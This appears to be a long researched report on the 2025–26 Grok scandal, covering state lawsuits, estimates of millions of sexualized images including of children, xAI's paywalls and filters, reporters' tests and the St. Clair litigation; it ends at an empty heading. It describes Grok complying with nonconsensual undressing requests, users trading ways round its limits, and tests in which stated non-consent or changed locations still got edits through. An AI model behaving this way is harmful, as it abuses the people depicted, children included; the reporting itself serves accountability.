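On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general of US states and territories, including New York's, wrote to xAI. They alleged that the ability to make nonconsensual intimate images "appeared to be a feature, not a bug," and that Grok "seemed to be actually encouraging this behavior by design," as quoted in CNHI's *Pa.’s Sunday joins AGs’ call on Musk’s xAI to disable chatbot*. As support, they cited spicy mode, text models that xAI built for explicit conversations, and the company's use of both as selling points. They also considered Grok unusual because it is connected to a social network with a huge user base, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Their demands included giving all X users control over whether Grok can edit their content, as listed in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney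 General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

Baltimore alleged in March that other developers had recognized the danger and built guardrails, while xAI "chose a different course." Its complaint cites SpeechMap.AI, which called Grok the most permissive language model it had tested, and the nonprofit SaferAI, which ranked xAI last among its peers on the maturity of its risk management. Both findings fit the allegation, but the first concerns text and the second concerns risk management in general, so neither measures how Grok's image filters worked.

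Virginia and Oregon are more direct about motive in their November lawsuits, which they brought under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that the company saw a market opportunity and "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to promote a lagging product, then failed to act promptly when users openly traded ways around the remaining limits. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* accuses xAI of letting Grok's creators "sideline consent to turn a profit." Oregon is more specific about the missing protections, alleging that Grok lacked adequate pre-release testing by people trying to break it, adequate filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluations, and effective monitoring of how users got past restrictions. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones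 Hold Grok* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield alleges that the company "knowingly designed" the product without obviously necessary safeguards.

No court has ruled on these allegations, and some are better supported than others. xAI clearly chose to permit adult nudity, since it sold the feature and Musk defended it. It also had ample warning about explicit images of real people. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Grok* (2026) dates explicit deepfakes from the Grok account on X to the summer of 2025, and the coalition wrote to the authorities that August. The restriction on uploaded photographs suggests that someone at xAI understood the risk and knew one way to reduce it, so the lack of a similar restriction on X is harder to excuse as an oversight. This evidence doesn't show that anyone wanted sexual images of children, which the company's rules banned and one of its filters was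 meant to stop.

The Grok account's post in early January that there had been "lapses in safeguards" is weak evidence, although Baltimore presents it as a confession by the company. The chatbot writes that account's replies, and it can produce a plausible apology without any knowledge of xAI's systems. There is better evidence of the failure itself. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating xAI's own policy, and that the images were later removed.

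In its first official response, on 3 January, X's safety account blamed users who prompted Grok to make CSAM and did not apologize for the tool, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (Belanger, 2026). In November the company told Silverman that protecting children was "non-negotiable" and that people who made such images had deliberately violated its terms and worked aggressively to get around its safeguards. It called for them to be prosecuted.

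The same statement describes classifiers that screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every output afterward. Oregon calls Grok's filtering inadequate, so the two sides may agree that filters existed but disagree about how well they worked. The statement is in the present tense and mentions that the company tightened its protections earlier in 2026. It doesn't say which of these classifiers were running in December 2025 or how many harmful requests they missed.

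## The surge of sexualized images in the winter of 2025–26 and how it was counted

Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. Estimates of how many were sexualized range from at least 1.8 million to about 3 million, depending mostly on how "sexualized" is defined. People had asked Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025, but the practice became widespread only in the last days of December.

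### How the trend spread

The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for old requests to find out when the winter wave began. The earliest recent request it found that Grok had fulfilled came from a Canadian account on 17 December. On 27 December, two days after Musk promoted the "Edit image" button, a user in Southeast Asia was making such requests under several people's posts. By 30 December there were hundreds of requests. The search would have missed deleted posts, so the wave may have started somewhat earlier.

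The trend may have started with adult performers who used Grok to make sexualized pictures of themselves as advertising, according to Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made content. Other users "almost immediately" made similar requests about women who had apparently not agreed to it, as quoted in Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids*.

People made these requests in public, so anyone reading a thread could learn that Grok would comply and which words worked. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analyzed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies came from someone who had not written the original post. Many users copied each other. In a sample described in the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d*, more than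 half of the requests used the same or similar language whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone.

Objecting in public could attract more abuse. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw that users were asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and she assumed it would refuse. Pictures of her nearly naked circulated, and after she protested on X, other users asked for more explicit ones, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). A costume performer who uses the name Mikomi posted a warning that she did not consent to edits and tried blocking Grok, but neither worked, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. One user, knowing that she had survived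 cancer, asked Grok to make her bald. In the same report, Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specializes in online sex crimes, attributes the scale of the abuse to Grok being free, as it was on X until 9 January, and having built-in distribution.

Musk gave the trend a larger audience. On 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it, according to The New York Times. The first picture apparently began as someone else's edit. According to Techdirt, a technology blog, someone had asked Grok to put a bikini on the actor Ben Affleck in a well-known picture of him smoking, and Musk then had Grok replace Affleck's head with his own. Musk called the result "perfect." On 2 January, the day French ministers reported X to prosecutors, he posted laughing emojis in response to bikini edits of famous people. When a user compared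 their feed to a bar packed with women in bikinis, he replied with another laughing emoji. The next day he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it.

It is hard to tell how much Musk's posts contributed. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before them and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days that began with 31 December. The Times dates the surge in interest to his posts, but *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online hate, dates it to 29 December, soon after the editing button appeared. The Center used a total of 4.6 million images for a period that began two days earlier than the Times's and ended on the same day. If the totals are comparable, Grok posted some 200,000 images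 on 29 and 30 December. That would mean roughly 16,000 images a day in the week before, 100,000 a day on those two days and almost 500,000 a day afterward. Requests were therefore probably rising fast before Musk's posts, and then rose about fivefold after them. News coverage and the holidays may have added to that second rise.

On 6 January, during the surge, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement over four days that month had been the highest in the company's history. His announcement did not mention the images.

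### Five counts and what each one covered

Several groups tried to measure the surge as it happened or soon after. Besides the sources above, Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, followed the Grok account for 24 hours.

| Who counted | Dates | Material | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images from the Grok account | People in "minimal attire," such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of images |
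| Reuters | Ten minutes at midday, US Eastern time, on 2 January | Public requests to Grok | Attempts to put someone in a photograph in a bikini | 102 attempts; Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with 7 |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images from the Grok account | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour, with 85% of Grok's images sexualized |
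| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, out of 4.4 million in the whole period | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images | Photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million |

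The Center's estimate is the most widely quoted and the easiest to check. Its researchers had an AI model sort the 20,000 sampled images. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, according to Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, and it labeled 12,995 images as sexualized. The rest is multiplication:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 0.64975

0.64975 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

The Center gives the total as 4.6 million images, but its exact result of 3,002,712 sexualized images implies a total of about 4.62 million. Over 11 days, the sexualized images averaged about 190 a minute.

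Since the sample was random, the error from looking at only 20,000 images is small. For a share p in a sample of n images, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.0066

or about 31,000 images out of 4.62 million. If the Center had drawn other samples of the same size, nearly all of them would have given an estimate within about 1% of the true figure for this classifier.

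Mistakes by the classifier matter more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged images that are sexualized, and recall (R), the share of sexualized images that the classifier flags. The formula is F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R). If both rates are 95%, the classifier wrongly flags as many images as it misses, so the total is right. But a classifier with 91% precision and 99% recall also scores about 95%, and it flags too many images. The true total would then be near 2.8 million. If the two rates were reversed, it would be near 3.3 million. So the figure of 3 million could be off by a quarter of a million or more in either direction, although an error of that size would still leave the total in the millions.

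Press accounts differ on the period. The Center counted from the start of 29 December to the end of 8 January, which is 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also gives 11 days but ends the period on 9 January, which would make 12. The Times put the Center's 65% directly after its own nine-day total of 4.4 million, and a reader could easily combine the two, which would give only 2.9 million.

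### The images of children

In the Center's sample, 101 images appeared to show children in a sexualized way. Each sampled image represented about 231 on X (4.62 million ÷ 20,000), so the Center estimated 23,338 such images, an average of one every 41 seconds.

This number is much less certain than the 3 million because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. A count of rare, independent events typically varies between samples by about its square root, which here is 10. Adding and subtracting twice that gives a 95% range of 81 to 121 images in the sample, or about 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The margin is 20%, compared with 1% for all sexualized images.

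The researchers' method of identifying children probably made the count too low. They used AI to find candidate images, then checked by hand that each person was clearly under 18. The check removed adults the software had mistaken for children, but it could not restore children the software had missed. It also left out older teenagers who might pass for 18. The 23,000 figure covers only photorealistic pictures, and Red Hot Cyber mentions about 9,900 more in a cartoon style. But a child in ordinary swimwear met the Center's definition, so the figure is not an estimate of how much CSAM Grok made. The researchers took steps to avoid viewing any CSAM.

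AI Forensics also examined 20,000 images and found far fewer. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of them, about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. That is a share of all the images, not just the sexualized ones. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a later AI Forensics policy brief, added a note that these people were not necessarily in minimal attire. It also changed "18 years old or younger" to "under 18," which excludes 18-year-olds. Bouchaud reviewed the 400 by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the children in the generated images looked younger than five.

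Thirty out of 20,000 is 0.15%, less than a third of the Center's 0.5%. That rate would give about 7,000 among 4.62 million images. Chance alone can't explain the gap. Bouchaud's period ended a week earlier, and the count covered only girls and women in revealing clothes, while the Center also included boys and sexual poses. The choice of definition and dates therefore affects the estimate for children more than sampling error does.

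Many of the teenagers in Bouchaud's sample had used Grok innocently. They posted pictures of themselves with requests such as "depict me as a ballerina," and other users then added requests of their own. Under one such post, users asked Grok to put the girl in a Nazi uniform, then in a bikini and finally in a sexually explicit pose, and Grok complied each time.

On 15 January, a week after the period ended, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample (about 29 of 101) were still accessible on X, according to Engadget. If the same share held outside the sample, several thousand remained online. One of the images still accessible was a child's before-school selfie that a user had Grok alter to show her in a bikini. Eight months later, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on new findings from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

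No comparable figure exists for adults, although Bouchaud found on 2 January that most of the material was still up. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had edited a photograph of her and her boyfriend in a bar. One had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the other had it replace the bikini with dental floss. Maddie and her friends reported the images to X but received no answer, and they were still up when Bloomberg published its report a week later.

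### Why the results differ

The Times's estimate of 1.8 million is lower than the Center's 3 million partly because it included only women, while the Center's included anyone. If 81% of the people in revealing clothes were women, as in Bouchaud's sample, the Center's total for women would be about 2.4 million. The Times also covered two fewer days, but that explains little of the remaining gap, since Grok posted most of its images after 30 December. The rest probably comes from how each defined a sexualized image. The Center counted any photorealistic image of a person in swimwear, while the Times used one AI model to find women and a second to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Times called its estimate conservative.

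The Center's estimate works out to about 11,400 sexualized images an hour, the Times's to 8,300 and Oh's to 6,700. Oh's rate is the lowest even though she found the highest sexualized share, 85%. If that share and her hourly count describe the same images, the Grok account was posting only about 7,900 images of any kind an hour, compared with an average of some 20,000 in the Times's data. Either 5 January was a slow day or her collection missed many posts. Her figure is therefore better used as a minimum for that day than as a rate for the whole surge.

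Oh also compared X with the other top five websites for such images, which averaged 79 new ones an hour. TechSpot takes this as their combined output, which would mean Grok made about 85 times as many. Bloomberg's wording could also mean 79 for each site, in which case the ratio falls to about 17. The Times compared Grok's output with that of MrDeepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those were sexual videos, while many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, so the comparison is better for scale than for severity.

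Reuters' count was much lower than the others. It found 28 full or partial successes in ten minutes, or 168 an hour, a fortieth of Oh's rate three days later. Reuters reviewed only public requests to put people in bikinis, and it did not claim to know the full scale. Most of those requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes. Deletions also affect the larger counts, because researchers who collect posts days later will miss any that users or X have already removed.

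The short review has an advantage over the others because it includes failed attempts. Grok fulfilled 27% of the requests at least in part. The samples of finished images exclude requests that Grok refused, so the Center's 65% is a share of Grok's output and provides little evidence of how often its safeguards worked. Even the 27% is uncertain evidence of that, because a request may have gone unanswered due to a filter, an account limit or an overloaded service.

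### Consent, age and private images

None of these counts measures consent. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so its count of 3 million includes images of invented people, performers' pictures of themselves and photographs that were already sexual before Grok edited them. Bouchaud's data on replies come closest, because strangers who mention Grok in reply to a woman's post have rarely asked her permission. But the 97.5% figure covers every kind of mention, including questions about the news, and only about a quarter of the mentions were requests for images. The AI Forensics policy brief incorrectly describes all 50,000 posts as prompts for image generation.

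The women in Bouchaud's images had a median apparent age of 22.5, so many looked close enough to 18 that a small error in judging age could misclassify them as minors or adults. Nobody has established how many different people the images show. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, but several users could target the same woman, as they did with Yukari.

Every count in the table also excludes images that people made privately on Grok's website and app. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* describes some of these. Bouchaud reviewed a cache of about 1,200 archived links to Grok Imagine, about 800 of which still held images or videos. They included full nudity, sexual violence and videos of real celebrities in sexual acts. Almost 10% appeared to show very young people in sexual activity. AI Forensics later analyzed 2,000 conversations with Grok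 and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sex.

These proportions do not apply to Grok Imagine as a whole. The links were public because someone had shared them. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* explains that Google could index a page once a user had pressed the "share" button. WIRED also took some links from a forum for deepfake pornography. People who share such links may make more extreme material than the average user, or may be less careful. But the review shows that the site could produce images far more explicit than those in the public threads, and that counting posts on X underestimates Grok's total output by an unknown amount.

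The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) gives a more serious example. Users of a dark web forum, which ordinary browsers can't reach, boasted of using Grok Imagine to make topless images of girls aged 11 to 13. Analysts at the foundation, a British group that handles reports of child sexual abuse material, found criminal images of children that age that appeared to have been made with the tool. A sample of posts from X would not include these images.

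Outside researchers also depend on X for access. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, from investigating such images.

### The company's replies

The company could have settled much of this from its own records, but it gave no figures in response to the early reports. X did not answer Reuters or Bloomberg, and neither X nor xAI answered the Times. xAI had replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked earlier about sexualized images of children on the platform.

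On 14 January Musk denied being aware of "any naked underage images" from Grok. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) repeated his denial in September. The Center's count does not contradict the denial, because a picture of a child in a bikini isn't a naked one. The foundation's findings, published six days before Musk's statement, on 8 January, are harder to reconcile with it.

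## The restrictions the company introduced and whether they worked

From January to March 2026, xAI limited most of Grok's image tools to paying users in stages. It also announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Sexualized images soon made up a much smaller share of what Grok posted on X. But in late January, reporters could still get such images from Grok, both on X and in the separate app. By June, the company had not shown Canada's privacy regulator that its new safeguards worked.

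### The limits of January 2026

X Corp. began its crisis protocol on 28 December 2025 and started searching for offending posts. The first technical limits came eleven days later, on 8 January, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The commissioner had investigated both companies under PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's count covers almost exactly those eleven days.

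The best-known limit was a paywall. From 8 January (9 January in some accounts, perhaps because of time zones), only people with an X Premium subscription could get pictures from the public Grok account. The paywall did not cover the "Edit image" button, which, according to the commissioner, sent users to Grok's website, where they could edit the image and then post it on X. The website and the app remained free.

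xAI told the commissioner that on the same day it also stopped the public account from answering requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. X announced a block of this kind on 14 January, saying that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis." The change applied to paying users too, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported.

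The second part of the announcement was weaker. Grok would refuse to generate pictures of real people in revealing clothes only where such pictures were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. PBS described this as geo-blocking, which means changing how a service behaves based on where the user seems to be. Where the law covers only nudity, this restriction would not have blocked bikini pictures.

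Sources disagree on whether the block extended beyond the public account. xAI told the commissioner that it had applied the same measures to Grok's private chat on X, its website and its app on 14 January. Eight days later, The New York Times reported that the restrictions did not cover the website or app, where people could still make sexual content in private.

| Change | Public Grok account on X | Private Grok chat on X | Grok website and app |
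|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription limit, 8–9 January | Paying users only | Not covered | Not covered |
| Block on revealing edits, 14 January | Blocked for everyone | Blocked, according to xAI | Blocked, according to xAI; not covered, according to The New York Times |
| Subscription limit, March | No further change | No further change | Paying users only in the Imagine tab; limited free use in the chat tab |

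Gaps like these can arise when a company filters one product but not the image model that all its products share. A filter on the public account doesn't check requests made through the app, so if someone submits the same photograph and instruction there, only the app's own filters can stop them. A check on the model's output would cover every product, but it would have to work with their different rules, some of which allowed adult nudity.

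### Reporters' tests after the block

On 15 January, the day after the announcement, WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that the app and website were still producing photorealistic nude images of real people, including in Britain. Futurism lists their reports in a timeline of the scandal. The Times found that the public account now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but still dressed them in swimwear and other close-fitting clothes that covered more than a bikini.

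A male reporter at The Verge tried the tools on photographs of himself. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, in the chat on X and on the website, which did not require an account. The headline suggests that the filters may have protected women better than men. One reporter's test can't establish that, but it shows that people without a subscription could still get such edits.

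CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* describes a similar test on Monday 26 January. With a CBS reporter's consent, colleagues asked Grok to put the reporter in a transparent bikini. They used the free app and a verified account on X, from a device in Britain and through connections that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States. Grok made the edit for all three locations. X had promised to block such edits of real people whether or not they consented, so the reporter's consent doesn't weaken the test.

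Grok's reply to CBS stated that it did not know who was in the photograph and therefore treated the edit as fiction. If the filter worked that way, it protected celebrities but not private people. xAI sent CBS the same "Legacy media lies" reply it had sent Reuters.

Reuters ran the most systematic test, published in early February. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs and told it that the people in them were friends, co-workers or strangers who had not agreed to the edits. In the first round, Grok produced sexualized images 45 times, and in 31 of those cases the reporter had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In a second round, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Malwarebytes also notes that OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused identical prompts.

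These results are more damaging to xAI than those of the other tests. The users had told Grok outright that there was no consent, so no filter had to infer it from a photograph. The rivals' refusals also show that existing technology could handle such requests. Reporters wrote the prompts to resemble abuse, so the 67% is not a failure rate for ordinary users. It is also not comparable with the 27% that Reuters found among public requests on 2 January, so the higher figure does not show that the safeguards had become worse.

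Three governments had meanwhile blocked Grok and then restored access. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after xAI committed to removing certain tools that raised child safety concerns. Malaysia followed on 23 January, citing X's additional safety measures, and Indonesia on 1 February. CBS obtained its pictures three days after Malaysia restored access. It did not test Grok from any of the three countries, where the filters may have been stricter, so it is unclear whether the promises were kept there.

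### The March paywall and later changes

By 19 March, xAI had closed Grok Imagine to nonsubscribers on both the website and the app. According to the Canadian findings, these users lost the Imagine tab but could still make a limited number of pictures in the ordinary chat, so the change was not the complete paywall people often describe.

A paywall mainly reduces the number of requests. Much of the surge came from people copying a request they had just seen in a thread, and few of them would pay to join in. A subscription also leaves a payment record, which makes a user easier to identify and a ban harder to evade. xAI had made a similar argument in a privacy assessment, reasoning that requests from logged-in users are tied to accounts it can shut down.

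A paywall doesn't change what the model will draw for a subscriber. Suppose 1,000 people want to undress a classmate or colleague in photos, and 50 of them are willing to pay. The number of pictures may fall by 95%, but the people those 50 target are no safer. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the tool still has to decide which edits to allow.

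The company also earned money from the people who stayed. According to OPB, Virginia alleges that the January limit "simply made that generation profitable." Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that represents young people suing xAI, complains that the company later advertised Spicy mode as a benefit of paying. In January, state attorneys general, including New York's Letitia James, had demanded safeguards that did more than put such images behind a paywall, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*.

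Neither paywall addressed the apps that other companies build on Grok's models, since developers already paid to use the models. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that one such app made nude and sexually explicit pictures and videos of them (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). According to Lieff Cabraser, their complaint alleges that these apps' requests run on xAI's servers. If so, xAI could filter the requests itself instead of relying on each app's developer.

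xAI described several other improvements to the commissioner. It had made Grok better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting minors, had updated its real-time monitoring, and was searching social media for pictures that broke its rules. It was also testing a filter that takes more of a request's context into account. The commissioner accepted that these safeguards existed but found no proof that they worked, and noted that the companies themselves wrote mostly about what the measures "will improve."

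The commissioner had recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies showed that their safeguards were sufficient. They refused, calling a suspension unwarranted, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics. When the findings came out on 11 June, the commissioner considered the complaint justified and still unresolved.

That same month WIRED reported that Grok's website was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. According to Social Media Today, WIRED's reporters had reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations and found dozens of sexualized ones. IBTimes UK reported that xAI then removed the links they had found. The finding is better evidence of poor removal than of continued generation, since a picture online in June could have been made months earlier. Social Media Today, however, treats it as evidence that Grok was still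 making such pictures. Reporters also found the links before the company did, even though the pictures were on its own website and it had told the commissioner that it was checking proactively.

During the summer the company made editing more powerful. An update in late July added photo tools that could change people's clothes, Дорошенко reported on a Ukrainian technology site in *Grok Imagine навчився переодягати людей та малювати мерч*. Image 2.0 followed in August. Shops and designers have good reasons to want harmless edits, such as swapping one jacket for another. But a company that advertises clothing changes can't treat every such request as suspicious, so its filter has to identify which new outfits are sexual.

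Menin's demonstration in October showed that Grok would still sexualize a real person. The lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November allege that Grok can still make nonconsensual sexual images and advises users on how to get around its limits, according to The Record. Both complaints draw heavily on earlier news reports, but according to Popular AI, Virginia's investigators also ran their own tests shortly before filing. Their results were inconsistent, which suggests that Grok sometimes refused.

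Inconsistent refusals are an improvement on none, but they offer limited protection against a persistent user. If a filter stops 90% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about two in three. An effective system would therefore also have to notice repeated attempts and act against the account.

### How far the volume fell

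The clearest evidence that sexualised images declined comes from AI Forensics, which found people in minimal attire in 53% of Grok's images around the turn of the year. By 13–14 January the share was close to 10%, according to figures the Canadian commissioner cites. Most of this drop came before X announced its block on 14 January. The paywall and the unannounced filter of 8 January probably explain much of it, though the trend for such images may also have been fading by then.

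The total number of images also fell. The Times reported a significant reduction after the first paywall but gave no figure. The number of sexualized images therefore fell by more than their share did. For example, if Grok had posted half as many images as before and the sexualized share had fallen from 53% to 10%, the number of sexualized images would have dropped by about 90%. In late January the Illinois Attorney General, one of the officials pressing xAI for stronger safeguards, acknowledged that the measures "appear to have reduced the volume."

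X Corp. itself reported a less impressive result, telling the commissioner in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. It did not explain what it counted as a violation or give the total before and after, and the commissioner objected that nobody could tell how many images remained. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate implies 11,400 images an hour, and half of that would still be about 137,000 a day. X may have been counting something much narrower, though, such as posts its moderators had confirmed broke the rules.

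There is no comparable evidence for the website and app. When the commissioner asked xAI how many harmful deepfakes of adults and children it had generated there, the company replied that it had no reliable way to tell. X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts with CSAM or nonconsensual intimate images after reports from Canadian users, but that figure depends on people noticing and reporting the posts.

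### Suspensions, police reports and a lawsuit

X suspended accounts that repeatedly or seriously broke its rules and reported some of them to the police, according to the commissioner. It also gave its safety staff stricter guidelines on 16 and 22 January. In its November statement to Silverman, the company said it still acts against accounts and notifies law enforcement when people try to get around its safeguards. Neither source gives the number of suspensions.

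US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to the Oregon complaint, reports from xAI and X Corp. together rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon presents this as evidence of weak safeguards, but it could equally mean that the companies were searching more for illegal material. The totals also include ordinary uploads to X that are unrelated to Grok. Most of xAI's own reports initially lacked the information that investigators need, so having more of them doesn't necessarily lead to more arrests.

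Some cases did reach the police. In South Carolina, a woman learned on 26 February that her father had been arrested on charges related to possessing and distributing CSAM. She alleges that he used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor, and he did not share the altered images on X, according to KQED. By early March, Irish police had 244 open investigations into images made with Grok, about half of them involving CSAM.

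In a Wyoming case, a woman in her 20s alleges that her stepfather used Grok to produce about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph, according to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. Her lawyer told NPR that, according to investigators, the stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models (Michigan Public, 2026). The suit also alleges that the company did not adequately report such material. If the number is right, thousands of requests based on the same photograph failed to trigger an effective check, a problem that has little to do with how well a filter judges any single request.

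In the summer of 2026 the company sued an Arkansas photographer, accusing him of using Grok to make sexually explicit images of minors from photographs of his clients. It argued that he bears full legal responsibility for the images, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026). The suit is consistent with Musk's position since January. He has blamed the people who make the requests and insisted that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal," according to Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk’s xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026). But the company's accusation against the photographer implies that Grok did not refuse.

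Suing or arresting a user may deter others, but it comes after the pictures exist and works only if their maker has been identified. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada had already rejected the argument behind the suit. xAI and X Corp. argued that users are primarily responsible for what they generate, so the companies did not need consent from the people pictured. The commissioner found both companies accountable because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public commercially.

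## Legal claims over the images in New York and elsewhere

The Canadian commissioner's finding that xAI and X Corp. are accountable for Grok's pictures does not bind American courts. People in the United States have sued under older laws, some written to address faulty machines or misleading advertising. The rulings reported so far mostly settle which court will hear a case and leave open whether the company is liable.

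### Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit

Ashley St. Clair, a 27-year-old political commentator in New York City, has a son with Musk. On 15 January 2026 she sued xAI in the New York Supreme Court, the state's main trial court. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, she alleges that Grok altered a photograph of her fully dressed at 14 to show her in a bikini. Other pictures showed St. Clair, who is Jewish, as an adult in sexual positions or in a bikini with swastikas.

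She had already complained to X. By her account, the platform first replied that the pictures broke no rules and later promised not to allow alterations without her consent. X then took away her paid subscription and her ability to earn money from an account with a million followers, while more pictures appeared. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, a law review post about the case, attributes the promise to Grok. If the chatbot wrote it, the promise is weak evidence of what the company agreed to, but her complaints still put the company on notice.

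The plaintiff's main claims are based on product liability, the law on defective products. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists claims of defective design, manufacturing and marketing, along with negligence and unjust enrichment. She also claims emotional distress and public nuisance, and wants damages and a court order against further deepfakes.

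To win a defective design claim in New York, a plaintiff must show that the product was not reasonably safe and that its design was a substantial factor in the injury. A jury weighs the product's usefulness against its risks. Baldocchi takes this test from *Hoover v. New Holland*, a 2014 decision about a post-hole digger. For Grok, a jury might ask how much useful editing would have been lost if xAI had blocked edits that undress real people. X announced such a block on 14 January, the day before St. Clair sued. This suggests that a safer design was feasible, although courts restrict the use of later repairs as evidence of an earlier defect. xAI can reply that a chatbot is a service and that this law was not meant to cover humiliation.

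xAI responded within hours. It moved the case to the federal court in Manhattan and sued St. Clair in a federal court in northern Texas, seeking money from her. According to the company, she had accepted terms of service that require users to bring their lawsuits in Texas. Carrie Goldberg, her lawyer, called the countersuit "jolting" and told the Associated Press that she had never seen a defendant do this.

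The Manhattan judge denied St. Clair an immediate order against xAI but told the company to explain why she should not get one. The judge also asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). By July, a court had ordered the transfer. St. Clair had asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, to intervene through a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order from a higher court to a lower one. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that a judge refused to delay the transfer in the meantime because St. Clair had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed.

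In Texas, St. Clair asked Judge Reed O'Connor in April to dismiss xAI's suit as "jurisdictional bullying," according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). In the latest reported step, xAI urged the court in August to let the suit proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. The two sides were still disputing where the case should be heard seven months after St. Clair sued.

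### The fight over the Texas clause

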